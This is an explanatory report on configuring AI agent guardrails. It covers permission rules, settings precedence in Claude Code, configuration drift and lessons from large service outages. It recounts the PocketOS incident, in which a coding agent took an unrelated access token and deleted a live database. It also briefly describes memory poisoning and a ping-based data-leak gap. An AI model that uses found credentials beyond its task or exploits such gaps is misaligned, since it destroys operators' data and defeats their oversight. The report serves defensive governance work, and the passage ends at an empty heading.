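# Guardrail configuration in AI agent deployments: how safety rules are weakened and how to govern changes to them

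## What guardrail configuration is and how it goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can act as well as write. If a customer complains about a late parcel, for example, an agent can look up the order, issue a refund and email the customer. Because agents can act, companies that deploy them use guardrails, which are rules or mechanisms outside the model's training that limit, check or record what an agent does. Examples include a list of forbidden commands, a requirement that a person approve large payments, and a log of every action.

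Guardrail configuration consists of the editable settings that control which guardrails apply and how strictly. An administrator can often change one in minutes, and a wrong value can remove a protection while everything users see keeps working.

### Configuration, code and training

A model's developer trains it before release, which gives it general tendencies such as a reluctance to help with fraud. A company that rents the model usually cannot retrain it. Program code connects the model to its tools and carries out the calls it makes. Configuration adjusts how the finished system behaves. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices*, a chapter on running large services reliably, defines it loosely as "a human-computer interface for modifying system behavior".

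Code usually gets more care than configuration. According to Google, engineers change code in small steps, with reviews and tests, but a single configuration option can change a system dramatically, often in an untested environment. One bad firewall rule can lock administrators out of their own system. Configuration changes also trigger a large share of the outages that big online services record.

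Even so, the speed is a selling point. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), an announcement from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promotes rules that security, compliance and operations teams can set without modifying an agent's code. Someone who understands refund fraud can then adjust a refund limit without waiting for a programmer, but no programmer reviews the change unless the company arranges it.

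### The main kinds of setting

- Permission rules name the actions an agent may take freely, may take after asking, or may not take. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these are allow, ask and deny rules. Anthropic has the program check deny rules first, so a rule that denies a whole family of commands also blocks the one member of it that another rule allows.
- Approval modes decide when the agent stops for a person. For its coding agent Codex, OpenAI offers a mode called "on-request", in which the agent asks before it goes beyond its normal boundary, and one called "never", in which it does not stop to ask.
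- Sandbox and network limits confine the agent to certain files and destinations. By default, OpenAI turns Codex's network access off. For the company's own use of the tool, OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.
- System prompts are standing instructions in ordinary language, which the model reads along with the user's request. "Never delete customer records unless the user asks" would be typical.
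- Filter thresholds set the score at which a filter blocks a piece of text. AWS's content checks return scores from 0 to 1, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains, and the administrator chooses the cut-off. Where a high score means danger, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 lets more through.
- Monitoring settings decide what the system records and who receives the alerts. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a log of every decision to allow or deny an action. An alert that goes only to the inbox of someone who has left the company is no use to anyone.

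### Requested and enforced rules

System prompts differ from the rest of that list because they rely on the model to follow them. Developers train the model to give the system prompt weight, but it can still fail to comply, either by accident or because of manipulative input. Permission rules and network limits instead act through an enforcement point, the component that reads the rules and allows, blocks or holds an action. AWS places one at a gateway between the agent and its tools, where it checks each request against the rules before the tool runs. Filters combine both approaches, since software applies the threshold mechanically but the score often comes from another model, which can misjudge.

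Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", while instructions in a prompt, or in a project's file of standing instructions, shape what the model tries without changing what the program allows. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, goes further, arguing that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The paper's reason is that persistent attackers have kept defeating defences that rely on the model's own robustness. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that although system prompts are easy to read and document, treating them as proof of safety confuses written instructions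 with actual performance.

Enforced rules protect only if every route to the action passes through the enforcement point. Anthropic warns that its rules for shell commands match the text of the command, so they do not cover the same program when the agent starts it in a different form. It recommends a sandbox where the limit must hold. An enforcement point also applies whatever rules it has, including bad ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts an administrator setting too permissive a policy among the human errors that a good design has to allow for.

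### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database), an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Within days, the founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It then found an access token, a string of characters that works as a key, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. That volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the volume.

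Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. At first, Crane could restore only a three-month-old copy, and rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were. Railway later recovered the data.

PocketOS had written rules against this kind of action. The rule the agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive or irreversible git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them, but it did not mention storage volumes. The agent also produced an apology listing the principles it had violated, which many headlines called a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Crane concluded that "System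 prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

The enforced rules permitted the deletion. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token allowed far more than the job required. Railway's web dashboard also delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, while its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A more careful model would have avoided the loss, but a token that could only manage domains would have prevented it whichever model PocketOS used.

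### A hypothetical support company

Suppose a company's customer-support agents take 200,000 actions a day looking up orders, correcting addresses, answering questions and issuing refunds. A human must approve any refund above $200. These refunds make up 1 in 2,000 actions, so reviewers see 100 a day.

If the refund rule is only a sentence in the system prompt, the model will probably follow it most of the time. If the payment system holds every refund above $200 until a reviewer releases it, the limit applies even when the model fails to follow its instructions. An auditor might count only the payment hold as a control. A company may well want both, since the prompt instruction makes the agent less likely to attempt refunds that the payment system would hold.

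### How a setting goes wrong

An agent's rules usually come from several places, such as a company-wide policy, a project's files and a user's own preferences. The effective policy is the set of rules that results when the software combines them. Drift is a gap between the intended and the effective policy that builds up without anyone deciding to create it. For example, when Claude Code asks a user to approve a shell command, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that this can save a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Each approval may be sensible when the user gives it, but after some months the approvals add up to a policy that nobody chose. The PocketOS token is another example of drift, since nobody at the company had decided that an agent should be able to delete live data.

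People also switch guardrails off under pressure. Google names emergencies as one of the two usual occasions for configuring a system, and people are likely to remove an approval step that delays an urgent repair. Some products make this easy. Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts, which Anthropic says to use only in isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. If nobody remembers to restore the rule after the emergency, the following weeks without it may matter more than the first hour.

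An employee with legitimate access can change a rule alone, by mistake or on purpose. xAI said this happened to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok in 2025. An outsider with a stolen administrator account can make the same edit, and the log will show an authorised user. Attackers can also use files, because agents load settings and stored notes from them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application that put text from an untrusted source into the app's saved memories, which are meant for the user's own preferences. The application lacked a barrier between outside content and trusted storage.

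Finally, a well-chosen rule can have no effect because the software failed to load it. Claude Code skips certain malformed rules when it reads a settings file, and lists them in a warning when an interactive session starts. Skipping an allow rule causes an extra prompt, but skipping a deny rule means that an action someone meant to block is not blocked. The warning is of little use when an agent runs unattended.

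Designers have to decide in advance what a system does when its rules fail to load. A system that fails open keeps running without them, so at the support company 100 large refunds a day would go out unreviewed. One that fails closed stops, which could halt all 200,000 of the company's actions. One that fails stale uses the last valid copy of the rules, which is a reasonable compromise unless the new rules were meant to fix a flaw in the old ones.

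### Why a missing rule is silent

If an administrator at the support company mistypes the $200 limit as $20, refunds of $50 and $100 pile up in the approval queue, customers wait, and the reviewers complain the same morning. If the administrator types $2,000 instead, refunds between $200 and $2,000 go through without approval, so customers are content and the reviewers have less to do. Even if the approval rule disappears, 99.95% of the agents' actions run as they did the day before, so error rates and response times will hardly change.

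Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the general reason in 1975, in a list of design principles reprinted in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017). Normal use doesn't usually include attempts at improper access, so it doesn't reveal unintended openings. They concluded that a system should refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted. An error in a permission then tends to block somebody, who reports it, whereas an error in a prohibition tends to let something through, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

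AWS's own documentation contains a small, harmless mistake that makes a rule too strict. *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's guide to the language customers use to write these rules, says one employee may process refunds of "$500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below $500. The system denies anything that no rule permits, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail, and the employee would find out the first time they tried one. If the rule mistakenly permitted refunds of $5,000, the employee would see no error to report.

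The support company can apply this to its refund rule. "Agents may issue refunds, except that those above $200 need approval" is a broad permission with an exception, and losing the exception would let agents issue refunds of any size without approval. The company could instead write two permissions, one for refunds up to $200 and one for larger refunds with a recorded approval. Losing the second would block larger refunds, and customers would soon ask about the missing money. Splitting the rule does not protect against a wrong dollar amount in either permission.

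*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case of a silent omission. Claude Code required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but mistakenly let the network utility ping run without it. Developers had no reason to complain about the missing prompt, but security researchers showed that secrets could leak through the gap. Requiring approval for ping would close it, as would a network limit that applies to every program.

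This uneven feedback probably also loosens rules over time. Over-strict rules generate most of the complaints, so an administrator who adjusts rules mainly in response to complaints will mostly loosen them. A loosening change permits at least one action that the old rules blocked or held for approval, or reduces monitoring. A tightening change blocks or holds more actions, or adds monitoring, and permits nothing new.

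### Terms for managing changes

Several methods for catching bad changes come from computer security and from the running of large online services.

| Term | Meaning | At the support company |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | A technical requirement that a second authorised person approve a change before it takes effect | One manager proposes a $300 limit; the system waits for another to accept it |
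| Staged rollout | Releasing a change to growing shares of a fleet, with checks between stages | The new limit reaches 1% of agents, then 10%, then all |
| Canary | The small first group that receives a change in a staged rollout | The first 1% of agents |
| Planted test | A harmless request that the rules should block or hold, which staff send on purpose to see whether they do | A $250 refund on a dummy order |
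| Break-glass access | An emergency route around normal change procedure, with logging and a time limit | A duty manager can suspend the approval rule for one hour |
| Postmortem | A written account of an incident, its causes and the repairs that follow | A report on a week of unreviewed refunds |

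## What outage records show about configuration changes

Most public evidence on how configuration changes go wrong comes from outages, when an online service fails or becomes unusable. Large companies often publish postmortems, and researchers and industry groups collect them, but they have no common standard. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) contrasts cloud services with cars, whose reliability public agencies evaluate. The available figures come from companies' internal records, press reports and surveys, and measure different things.

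### Configuration's share of outages

Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers thousands of the company's postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of a program, which Google calls binary pushes, triggered 37% of the outages, and configuration pushes triggered 31%. The next most common trigger, a change in user behaviour, accounted for 9%, and hardware for 2%.

A trigger is the event that sets off an outage, while a root cause is the underlying weakness that made the event harmful. Google tallies root causes separately, and configuration is not among the top five, which are software (41%), failures in the development process (20%), complex system behaviour (17%), deployment planning (7%) and network failure (3%). An engineer can push a valid setting and expose a bug that has been in the program for years, in which case the trigger is a configuration push but the root cause is software.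 The 31% of outages triggered by configuration pushes therefore did not necessarily all involve a wrong value.

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) reported a lower figure in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* They searched news stories and published postmortems for 32 popular services, including Gmail and Netflix, and found 597 unplanned outages between 2009 and 2015. Configuration made up 10% of the known causes, behind upgrades (16%), network failures (15%) and bugs (15%).

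The 10% figure is configuration's share of all cause labels, and some outages had several labels. The researchers found no stated cause for 355 of the 597 outages. Configuration was a labelled cause in 34 of the other 242, or 14%. Of those 34 outages, 13 also had a bug label and 12 an overload label. The sample includes only outages that attracted public attention, which favours popular services and visible failures.

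Facebook already took configuration seriously when it recorded its figures. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes thousands of engineers making thousands of configuration changes a day. The company checked each change automatically, had another engineer review it and tried it on a small group of servers first. Changes that affected the main website also went through tests in a separate environment.

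At Facebook, 16% of high-impact incidents over three months involved configuration management, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, a summary of Facebook's paper. Facebook sorted the errors into easily spotted mistakes such as typos, load problems that were hard to predict, and faults that were actually in the code. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016), citing Facebook's study, reports that easily spotted mistakes made up 42% of the errors. In one case, a trial on a few servers found a problem and the change was rejected, but the engineer released it anyway, which caused crashes.

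In a narrower study, Meza, Xu and colleagues examined network incidents inside Facebook's data centres from 2011 to 2018. Misconfiguration caused 13% of them, according to the table that MaisonBisson's *Common root causes of intra data center network incidents at Facebook* reproduces. Hardware also caused 13%, and routine maintenance caused 17%.

The newest industry figures come from the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports a survey from February and March 2026. Of 122 respondents whose organisations had suffered major network outages in the past three years, 41% named failures of configuration or change management as a common cause. That was nine percentage points lower than a year earlier but still the most common answer. Of 74 respondents with major outages of IT systems or software,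 51% named configuration and 53% named faults in software or firmware, a difference of one respondent.

Respondents could choose up to three causes, so these percentages show how many people mentioned configuration and don't directly measure its share of outages. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of their own surveys as "fair/good" and that of public outage reports as "poor". The "poor" rating also applies to much of the material Gunawi and colleagues used.

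| Source | Period | Sample | Figure for configuration | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2010–2017 | Thousands of internal postmortems | 31% | Outages that a configuration push triggered |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 2009–2015 | 597 public outages, 242 with a known cause | 10% | Labels for known causes |
| Continuous Delivery 2.0 | Three months, in a 2015 paper | High-impact incidents at Facebook | 16% | Incidents related to configuration management |
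| MaisonBisson | 2011–2018 | Network incidents in Facebook's data centres | 13% | Incidents with misconfiguration as root cause |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Three years to early 2026 | 122 respondents with major network outages | 41% | Respondents who named it among up to three causes |
| Donnellan and colleagues | Three years to early 2026 | 74 respondents with major IT-system outages | 51% | Respondents who named it among up to three causes |

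These differences in counting probably explain much of the spread from 10% to 51%. In all the sources, configuration is a common cause of failure in large services.

### Risk per change

Comparing the risk of each type of change requires knowing how many changes people made, as well as the share of outages each type triggered. Suppose a company makes 10,000 binary pushes and 100,000 configuration pushes, and has 1,000 outages with the same mix of triggers as Google's. Binary pushes trigger 370 of the outages, or 3.7 per 100 pushes, while configuration pushes trigger 310, or 0.31 per 100. Each configuration push is about one twelfth as likely to trigger an outage as a binary push.

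In general, if a company makes *r* configuration pushes for every binary push, the risk of one configuration push relative to one binary push is

(31 ÷ 37) ÷ *r* ≈ 0.84 ÷ *r*.

Each configuration push would be riskier than a binary push only if Google made fewer than 84 configuration pushes for every 100 binary pushes. Google's figures do not include the number of pushes, so the actual ratio is unknown. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a review of the paper of the same name, reports that configuration changes at Facebook outnumbered code changes by orders of magnitude. If Google's ratio were 100 to 1, each configuration push would carry less than a hundredth of the risk of a binary push. This is only an illustration, because it combines Facebook's frequencies with Google's outages.

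The high share might therefore only reflect the number of changes. *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, rejects this explanation but gives no counts. Its main reasons are that companies have put more effort into safe release tools for code than for configuration, and that engineers seldom test a configuration value before it goes live. Netflix, for example, could release code region by region well before it could do the same with configuration.

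A reader commenting on the post noted that it can be hard to classify an outage as a code failure or a configuration failure. Engineers often release new code switched off and turn it on later with a setting, as Facebook did when launching features. A bug in that code first appears when someone changes the configuration.

A low average risk would also be a poor reason to relax the controls on guardrails. Facebook's configuration changes included product experiments and adjustments to the amount of memory reserved for caching. An average made up mostly of changes like these is little help in judging how dangerous it is to raise the support company's refund limit. A count of outages also doesn't show how much damage each one did.

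### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors, where it speeds up delivery and blocks attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model works from a file of "features", the traits of a request that it takes into account. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every few minutes and sent it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how the file brought down much of the network:

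1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database that supplied the file. They wanted queries to run under individual users' accounts instead of a shared one, so that limits and access rights would apply more precisely.
2. The new permissions made the details of a second set of tables visible. The query that built the feature file did not specify which database it wanted, so it now returned duplicates, and the number of rows more than doubled.
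3. Cloudflare's distribution system sent the oversized file to every machine on the network.
4. The traffic software had a limit of 200 features, far above the 60 or so in normal use. The new file exceeded the limit, and the newest version of the software had no way of handling the error. It crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

Engineers were applying the permission change to the database gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database ran it. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again. The staff suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which is hosted elsewhere, happened to fail at the same time. Making the database change gradually gave the network little protection, because another system sent every file to the whole network, and it made the fault harder to diagnose.

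The first errors in customers' traffic appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file was responsible, and at 14:24 it stopped producing new ones. A good file restored most traffic at 14:30, and all services were back to normal by 17:06. Cloudflare's later *Code Orange* (2025) puts the disruption at about two hours and ten minutes, but Prince's timeline has three hours between the first errors and the main recovery. A database of outage durations could therefore record either figure, even for an outage as well documented as this one.

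### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall holds part of each request in memory to inspect the contents. Engineers began raising the maximum from 128 KB to 1 MB to protect more React sites. They released this change gradually.

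During the release, Cloudflare noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic and nobody needed it just then, so Cloudflare switched it off through its global configuration system, which sent changes to the whole fleet within seconds instead of in stages.

To switch off the tool, staff used a "killswitch" that disables a firewall rule. They had used it in earlier incidents and followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read the results that the rule would have produced. Because there were none, a bug that had been in the code for years caused an error for every affected request.

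The outage affected only websites that ran on an older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and used its managed firewall rules. Those sites accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic (ordinary web requests) that Cloudflare served. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and took full effect by 08:48. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50, and they had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12, about 25 minutes after the outage began.

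Cloudflare's engineers used a careful release process for the change they expected to affect customers, but the outage came from a change they thought affected none. Cloudflare releases software first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, and its system automatically reverses a release if it detects an anomaly. Configuration changes went through none of these steps. In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant delivery is often useful but "rarely necessary", and it planned to release configuration in stages too.

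### Google Cloud and CrowdStrike

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also involved both a cautious release and a fast one. Google's Service Control system checks requests against policies, including customer usage quotas. Google had released new code for the system region by region, but the code needed a particular kind of policy change to run, so it never ran during the rollout. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis*, by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, calls the code dormant.

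At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply globally, so the database copied the change around the world within seconds. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the blank fields made the new code crash repeatedly in every region the first time it ran. The code had neither appropriate error handling nor a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers enable new code gradually. In the copy of the report on the status page of Ventrata, a company affected by the outage, Google concluded that a flag would have exposed the problem in staging, before it reached customers.

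TheNote's *RESOLVED* (2025), a repost of Google's summary, puts the outage at three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49. According to Google's first statement, included in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, engineers restored most regions within two hours by bypassing the quota check. In one large region, the policy database became overloaded and recovery took longer.

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash can stop the whole computer. To respond quickly to new threats, the company sends out descriptions of suspicious behaviour without changing the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls these descriptions "configuration data" and traces the crashes of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch that had existed for months.

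In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of description with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare against them. In every test, the last field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The first few descriptions CrowdStrike released to customers also had a wildcard there and worked normally.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a description that required a real comparison in the 21st field. A checking tool had approved it, working from the definition with 21 fields. On customers' machines, the program tried to read a value beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The company's *Technical Details* notes that Linux and Mac computers did not use the file. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again.

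One of CrowdStrike's findings was that it had not released the description in stages. It has since added a canary stage and further stages, with time between them to look for problems. It also gave customers more control over when and where they receive such updates.

### What the four outages have in common

In all four outages, the data that changed was part of a protective system.

| Outage | What changed | Hidden fault | Check that would probably have caught it |
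|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | List of features for detecting bots | No handling for more than 200 features | Size check before distribution |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Firewall test rule, switched off | Code relied on results from a skipped rule | Trial of the killswitch on that type of rule |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Quota policy | No handling for blank fields | Rejection of policies with blank fields |
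| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Description of suspicious behaviour | 20 values for 21 fields | Test with a real value in the last field |

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike sent such data out quickly because threats change quickly, and Google did so because its quotas had to be the same everywhere. The receiving software did not check the data strictly enough, perhaps because it came from inside the company. Prince said one of the repairs would be for Cloudflare to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from users.

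Validation failed in different ways. CrowdStrike had a checking tool, but it relied on the wrong number. In Cloudflare's December outage, the instruction to disable the test rule was valid, so a format check would have passed it. A small trial on live traffic would probably have revealed the fault in all four cases, since the crashes began as soon as the software used the new data.

These outages also show why Google separates triggers from root causes. A configuration change triggered each one, but the change caused an outage only because the software had a bug. Improving only the software or only the rollout process would fix just part of the problem.

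The four famous outages are well documented because they were large and the companies published detailed accounts. They show how a fast change to protective data can bring down a service, but not how often such changes go wrong.

### How far the lessons apply to safety rules

Guardrail configuration resembles the data involved in these outages. It exists for protection, people sometimes need to change it quickly, and one edit to a shared policy can affect every agent at once. The reasons for checking a change and limiting how widely it first applies therefore hold for guardrails too.

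Outages and lost safety rules differ most in how people find out about them. At Cloudflare, automated systems detected both outages within about three minutes of the first effects. A lost approval rule at the support company would not set off an alarm like this. It would also not count as an event in Gunawi and colleagues' study, which included only events that made a service wholly or partly unavailable and that somebody reported publicly. The lost rule would meet neither condition.

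Suppose the support company makes 20 mistakes in its rules in a year, ten too strict and ten too loose. Complaints reveal nine of the strict ones, and an audit happens to find one of the loose ones. Nine of the ten recorded mistakes would then be too strict, and a manager might conclude that rules are rarely loosened by accident. The numbers are invented, but any process that finds mistakes mainly through complaints will be skewed toward strict ones.

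During Cloudflare's November outage, websites on the older version of its traffic software showed no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero. That score marked a request as a likely bot, so sites that blocked bots turned away real visitors, which their owners were likely to notice. If the faulty score had marked every visitor as human, the same sites would have let in every bot without showing an error.

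Cloudflare's email security service also lost access to one of its IP reputation sources, which made its spam detection less accurate. Mail still went through, and the company saw no critical effect on customers. The public knows about this because Prince included it in the account of a much more visible failure. A few hours of weaker spam filtering might not have led to a public postmortem by itself.

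Xu and colleagues examined configuration problems that customers had reported to a large storage company. They separated errors that appear at startup from "latent" errors, which stay hidden after the system starts. Latent errors made up 48% of all cases but 75% of the most severe ones. Many of them affected backups or the switch to a spare system, which nobody uses until something else has failed.

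In one example, the web proxy Squid had the wrong location for a program that it used only when archiving its logs. Squid ran for days before the error took effect, then hung for more than seven hours. The researchers also found that in six widely used programs, including Squid, between 5% and 39% of the reliability and recovery settings had no early check, depending on the program.

An approval rule that applies to 1 in 2,000 actions is like a backup setting, because most of the system's work doesn't involve it. A broken approval rule may be even harder to notice. People usually discover a faulty backup setting when they need the backup, but a $900 refund that should have required approval simply goes through.

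A configuration change may also disable alarms. According to Tang and colleagues, Facebook's configuration determined which data its monitoring collected, what counted as an anomaly and whom the system alerted. Someone who changes settings like these can weaken a guardrail and remove the alert about it in the same edit.

The time before detection also matters more for safety rules. At the support company's 100 large refunds a day, an approval rule that disappears for 25 minutes lets through about two of them unreviewed, and one that is missing for 30 days lets through 3,000. Cloudflare could restore most traffic by reversing a change, and visitors could then reload the page, but restoring the refund rule does not recover money that agents have already paid out. Fast rollback therefore helps much less when the change goes unnoticed.

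A format check will also catch fewer mistakes in safety rules. In three of the four outages, the data had a structural fault, such as too many entries, blank fields or a field that the program could not fill. A refund limit mistakenly set to $2,000 instead of $200 would pass a format check because it is a valid number in the right place. To catch the mistake, the company needs a record of the correct limit or a planted test.

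Some repairs for outages could weaken a guardrail. Google recovered by skipping its quota check. Hicks, observing from outside Cloudflare, reports in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage & Why One Change Can Have Widespread Impacts* that some websites bypassed Cloudflare during the November outage. Cloudflare's plans included letting traffic through without a bot score when a file is corrupt. An hour without bot scores may well be better for a news site than an hour offline, but stopping is often the safer choice for an agent that can pay out money or delete data.

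All four outages were also accidents. Nobody was trying to get a bad file past the checks or hide the result, as a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen administrator account might.

For these reasons, outage records probably undercount the changes that silently loosen a rule, by an unknown amount. Some of the missing cases appear in reports of data breaches or AI incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, but nobody can count the ones that went unnoticed. A company can get a better estimate for its own agents by logging every rule change and testing whether it lets the agents do anything they could not do before.

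## Finding out which rules an agent is under

A company can't tell whether a change loosened its rules unless it knows what the rules were before. Opening one settings file isn't enough, because an agent usually combines settings from several places, and some of them may never reach it. The work has four steps:

1. List every source that can supply a setting, including sources the company doesn't currently use.
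2. Work out precedence, the order that decides which value applies when two sources disagree.
3. Compute the effective policy for one agent on one machine, setting by setting.
4. Confirm the result by behaviour, using planted tests.

Claude Code is a good example to examine in detail because Anthropic documents its settings at length, and they are complicated enough that a careful administrator could get them wrong.

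### The five levels in Claude Code

Anthropic ranks the sources of Claude Code's settings in five levels. If two levels give different values for a setting that takes only one, the program uses the value from the higher level.

| Level, highest first | Where the settings are | Who normally changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | A central console, a device-management profile or a protected file on the machine | Administrators |
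| Command line | Options for one session | Whoever starts the session |
| Project local | A personal file inside the project | The developer, or Claude Code when the developer gives a standing approval |
| Shared project | A file in the project's code repository | Anyone on the team who can commit to the repository |
| User | A file in the developer's home directory | The developer |

Claude Code combines the entries in list settings, including permission rules, from every level, so a developer's own allow rules add to the company's. An administrator who reads only the managed level will miss some actions that agents can take without asking.

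Administrators can prevent this with a lock called `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore all allow, ask and deny rules from the lower levels. Anthropic therefore tells administrators to move the ones they rely on into the managed settings. For example, if a team's shared project file has a rule against touching the production database, turning on the lock disables that rule, even though the change looks like a tightening.

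Allow rules in the shared project file take effect only after the developer marks the folder as trusted, while deny and ask rules there apply immediately. Some environment variables, which are values set outside any settings file, override a setting at any level. For a few security settings, a stricter value from a lower level applies even if the managed value is looser. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code kept the project-local file in whichever directory the developer started it from. It now uses the top of the repository in most cases, but Anthropic notes that it still reads a file left in the old location and applies the permission rules from both.

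### Several managed sources on one machine

The managed level can itself have more than one source. Anthropic ranks them in this order:

1. Remote settings, which Claude Code fetches from Anthropic's web console or from a gateway that the company runs.
2. Policies from device-management software, which companies use to configure their computers.
3. Managed settings files in a system directory on the machine.
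4. An area of the Windows registry that the user can edit, which Claude Code reads only when administrators have supplied nothing above it.

By default, Claude Code uses a mode called "first-wins", which applies only the highest-priority source that contains at least one ordinary setting. It ignores the other sources, even for settings that the chosen source leaves blank. The alternative mode, "merge", combines all the sources that administrators control.

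According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, how "merge" treats a setting depends on its type. Claude Code combines lists such as permission rules across sources, and for locks it uses the strictest value that any source sets. It takes each list of approved models or tool servers entirely from the highest-priority source that has one, because adding entries from lower sources would approve more models or servers. For most other settings, it uses the value from the highest-priority source that sets one, but it reads a few, such as the default permission mode, only from the top source.

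### A worked example

Suppose a company puts a managed settings file on every developer's machine. The file has two deny rules that stop the agent from reading a project's `.env` file (where programs often keep passwords and keys) and its `secrets` folder. It also disables the mode that skips permission prompts and turns on the lock that makes only managed permission rules apply. For months, this file is the only source of managed settings.

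The legal department then asks the company to keep records of agent sessions for 90 days instead of the default 30. An administrator sets that one value in the web console, which the company has never used for this purpose.

The console now contains an ordinary setting, so under "first-wins" it becomes the selected source and Claude Code skips the file.

| Setting | File only | File and console, "first-wins" | File and console, "merge" |
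|---|---|---|---|
| Deny rules for `.env` and `secrets` | In force | Not in force | In force |
| Mode that skips permission prompts | Disabled | Available | Disabled |
| Developers' own permission rules | Ignored | Count | Ignored |
| Retention of session records | 30 days | 90 days | 90 days |

Claude Code gives no warning about the skipped file, and developers are unlikely to complain about fewer restrictions. The file is still on every machine with the right contents, so an audit that only compares files against an approved copy would find nothing wrong.

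Anthropic documents some exceptions, settings that Claude Code reads from every administrator source in either mode. They include a lock that restricts the agent's network access to domains the administrators approve, the list of blocked tool servers, and a switch that turns off publishing to the web. Permission deny rules are not among the exceptions. The lock on permission rules is only a partial exception. In a skipped file, it still makes Claude Code discard allow rules supplied by another application that starts the session, but it no longer restricts the developer's own rules.

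The exceptions also depend on the version of the program. Claude Code began reading the list of blocked tool servers from every source in version 2.1.273, so two machines with identical settings can have different effective policies if one runs an older version.

The deny rules would disappear one machine at a time as each fetched the console's settings, and would remain in force in any session that can't fetch them. A scheduled job that logs in differently might still be unable to read `.env` when every laptop can, and a test of that job alone would pass.

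An administrator can fix this in two main ways. The first is to set "merge" in the console, which requires version 2.1.242 or later. The setting has to be in the console because Claude Code ignores the choice of mode in lower-ranked sources. Anthropic recommends "merge" only if administrators control every source, because it also brings in allow rules from the lower-ranked ones. The second way is to put the full policy in both the console and the file. Somebody then has to keep the copies identical, but the deny rules apply in either mode, even if only one of the two sources reaches a session.

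A similar thing can happen with Claude's desktop app, which in some deployments passes limits on network destinations and file access to the coding sessions it starts. By default, Claude Code ignores these limits when any source of administrator settings is present. Anthropic warns that the first managed setting deployed to a device, such as one that turns off local sessions, stops the app's own policies from applying.

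### How Codex combines its sources

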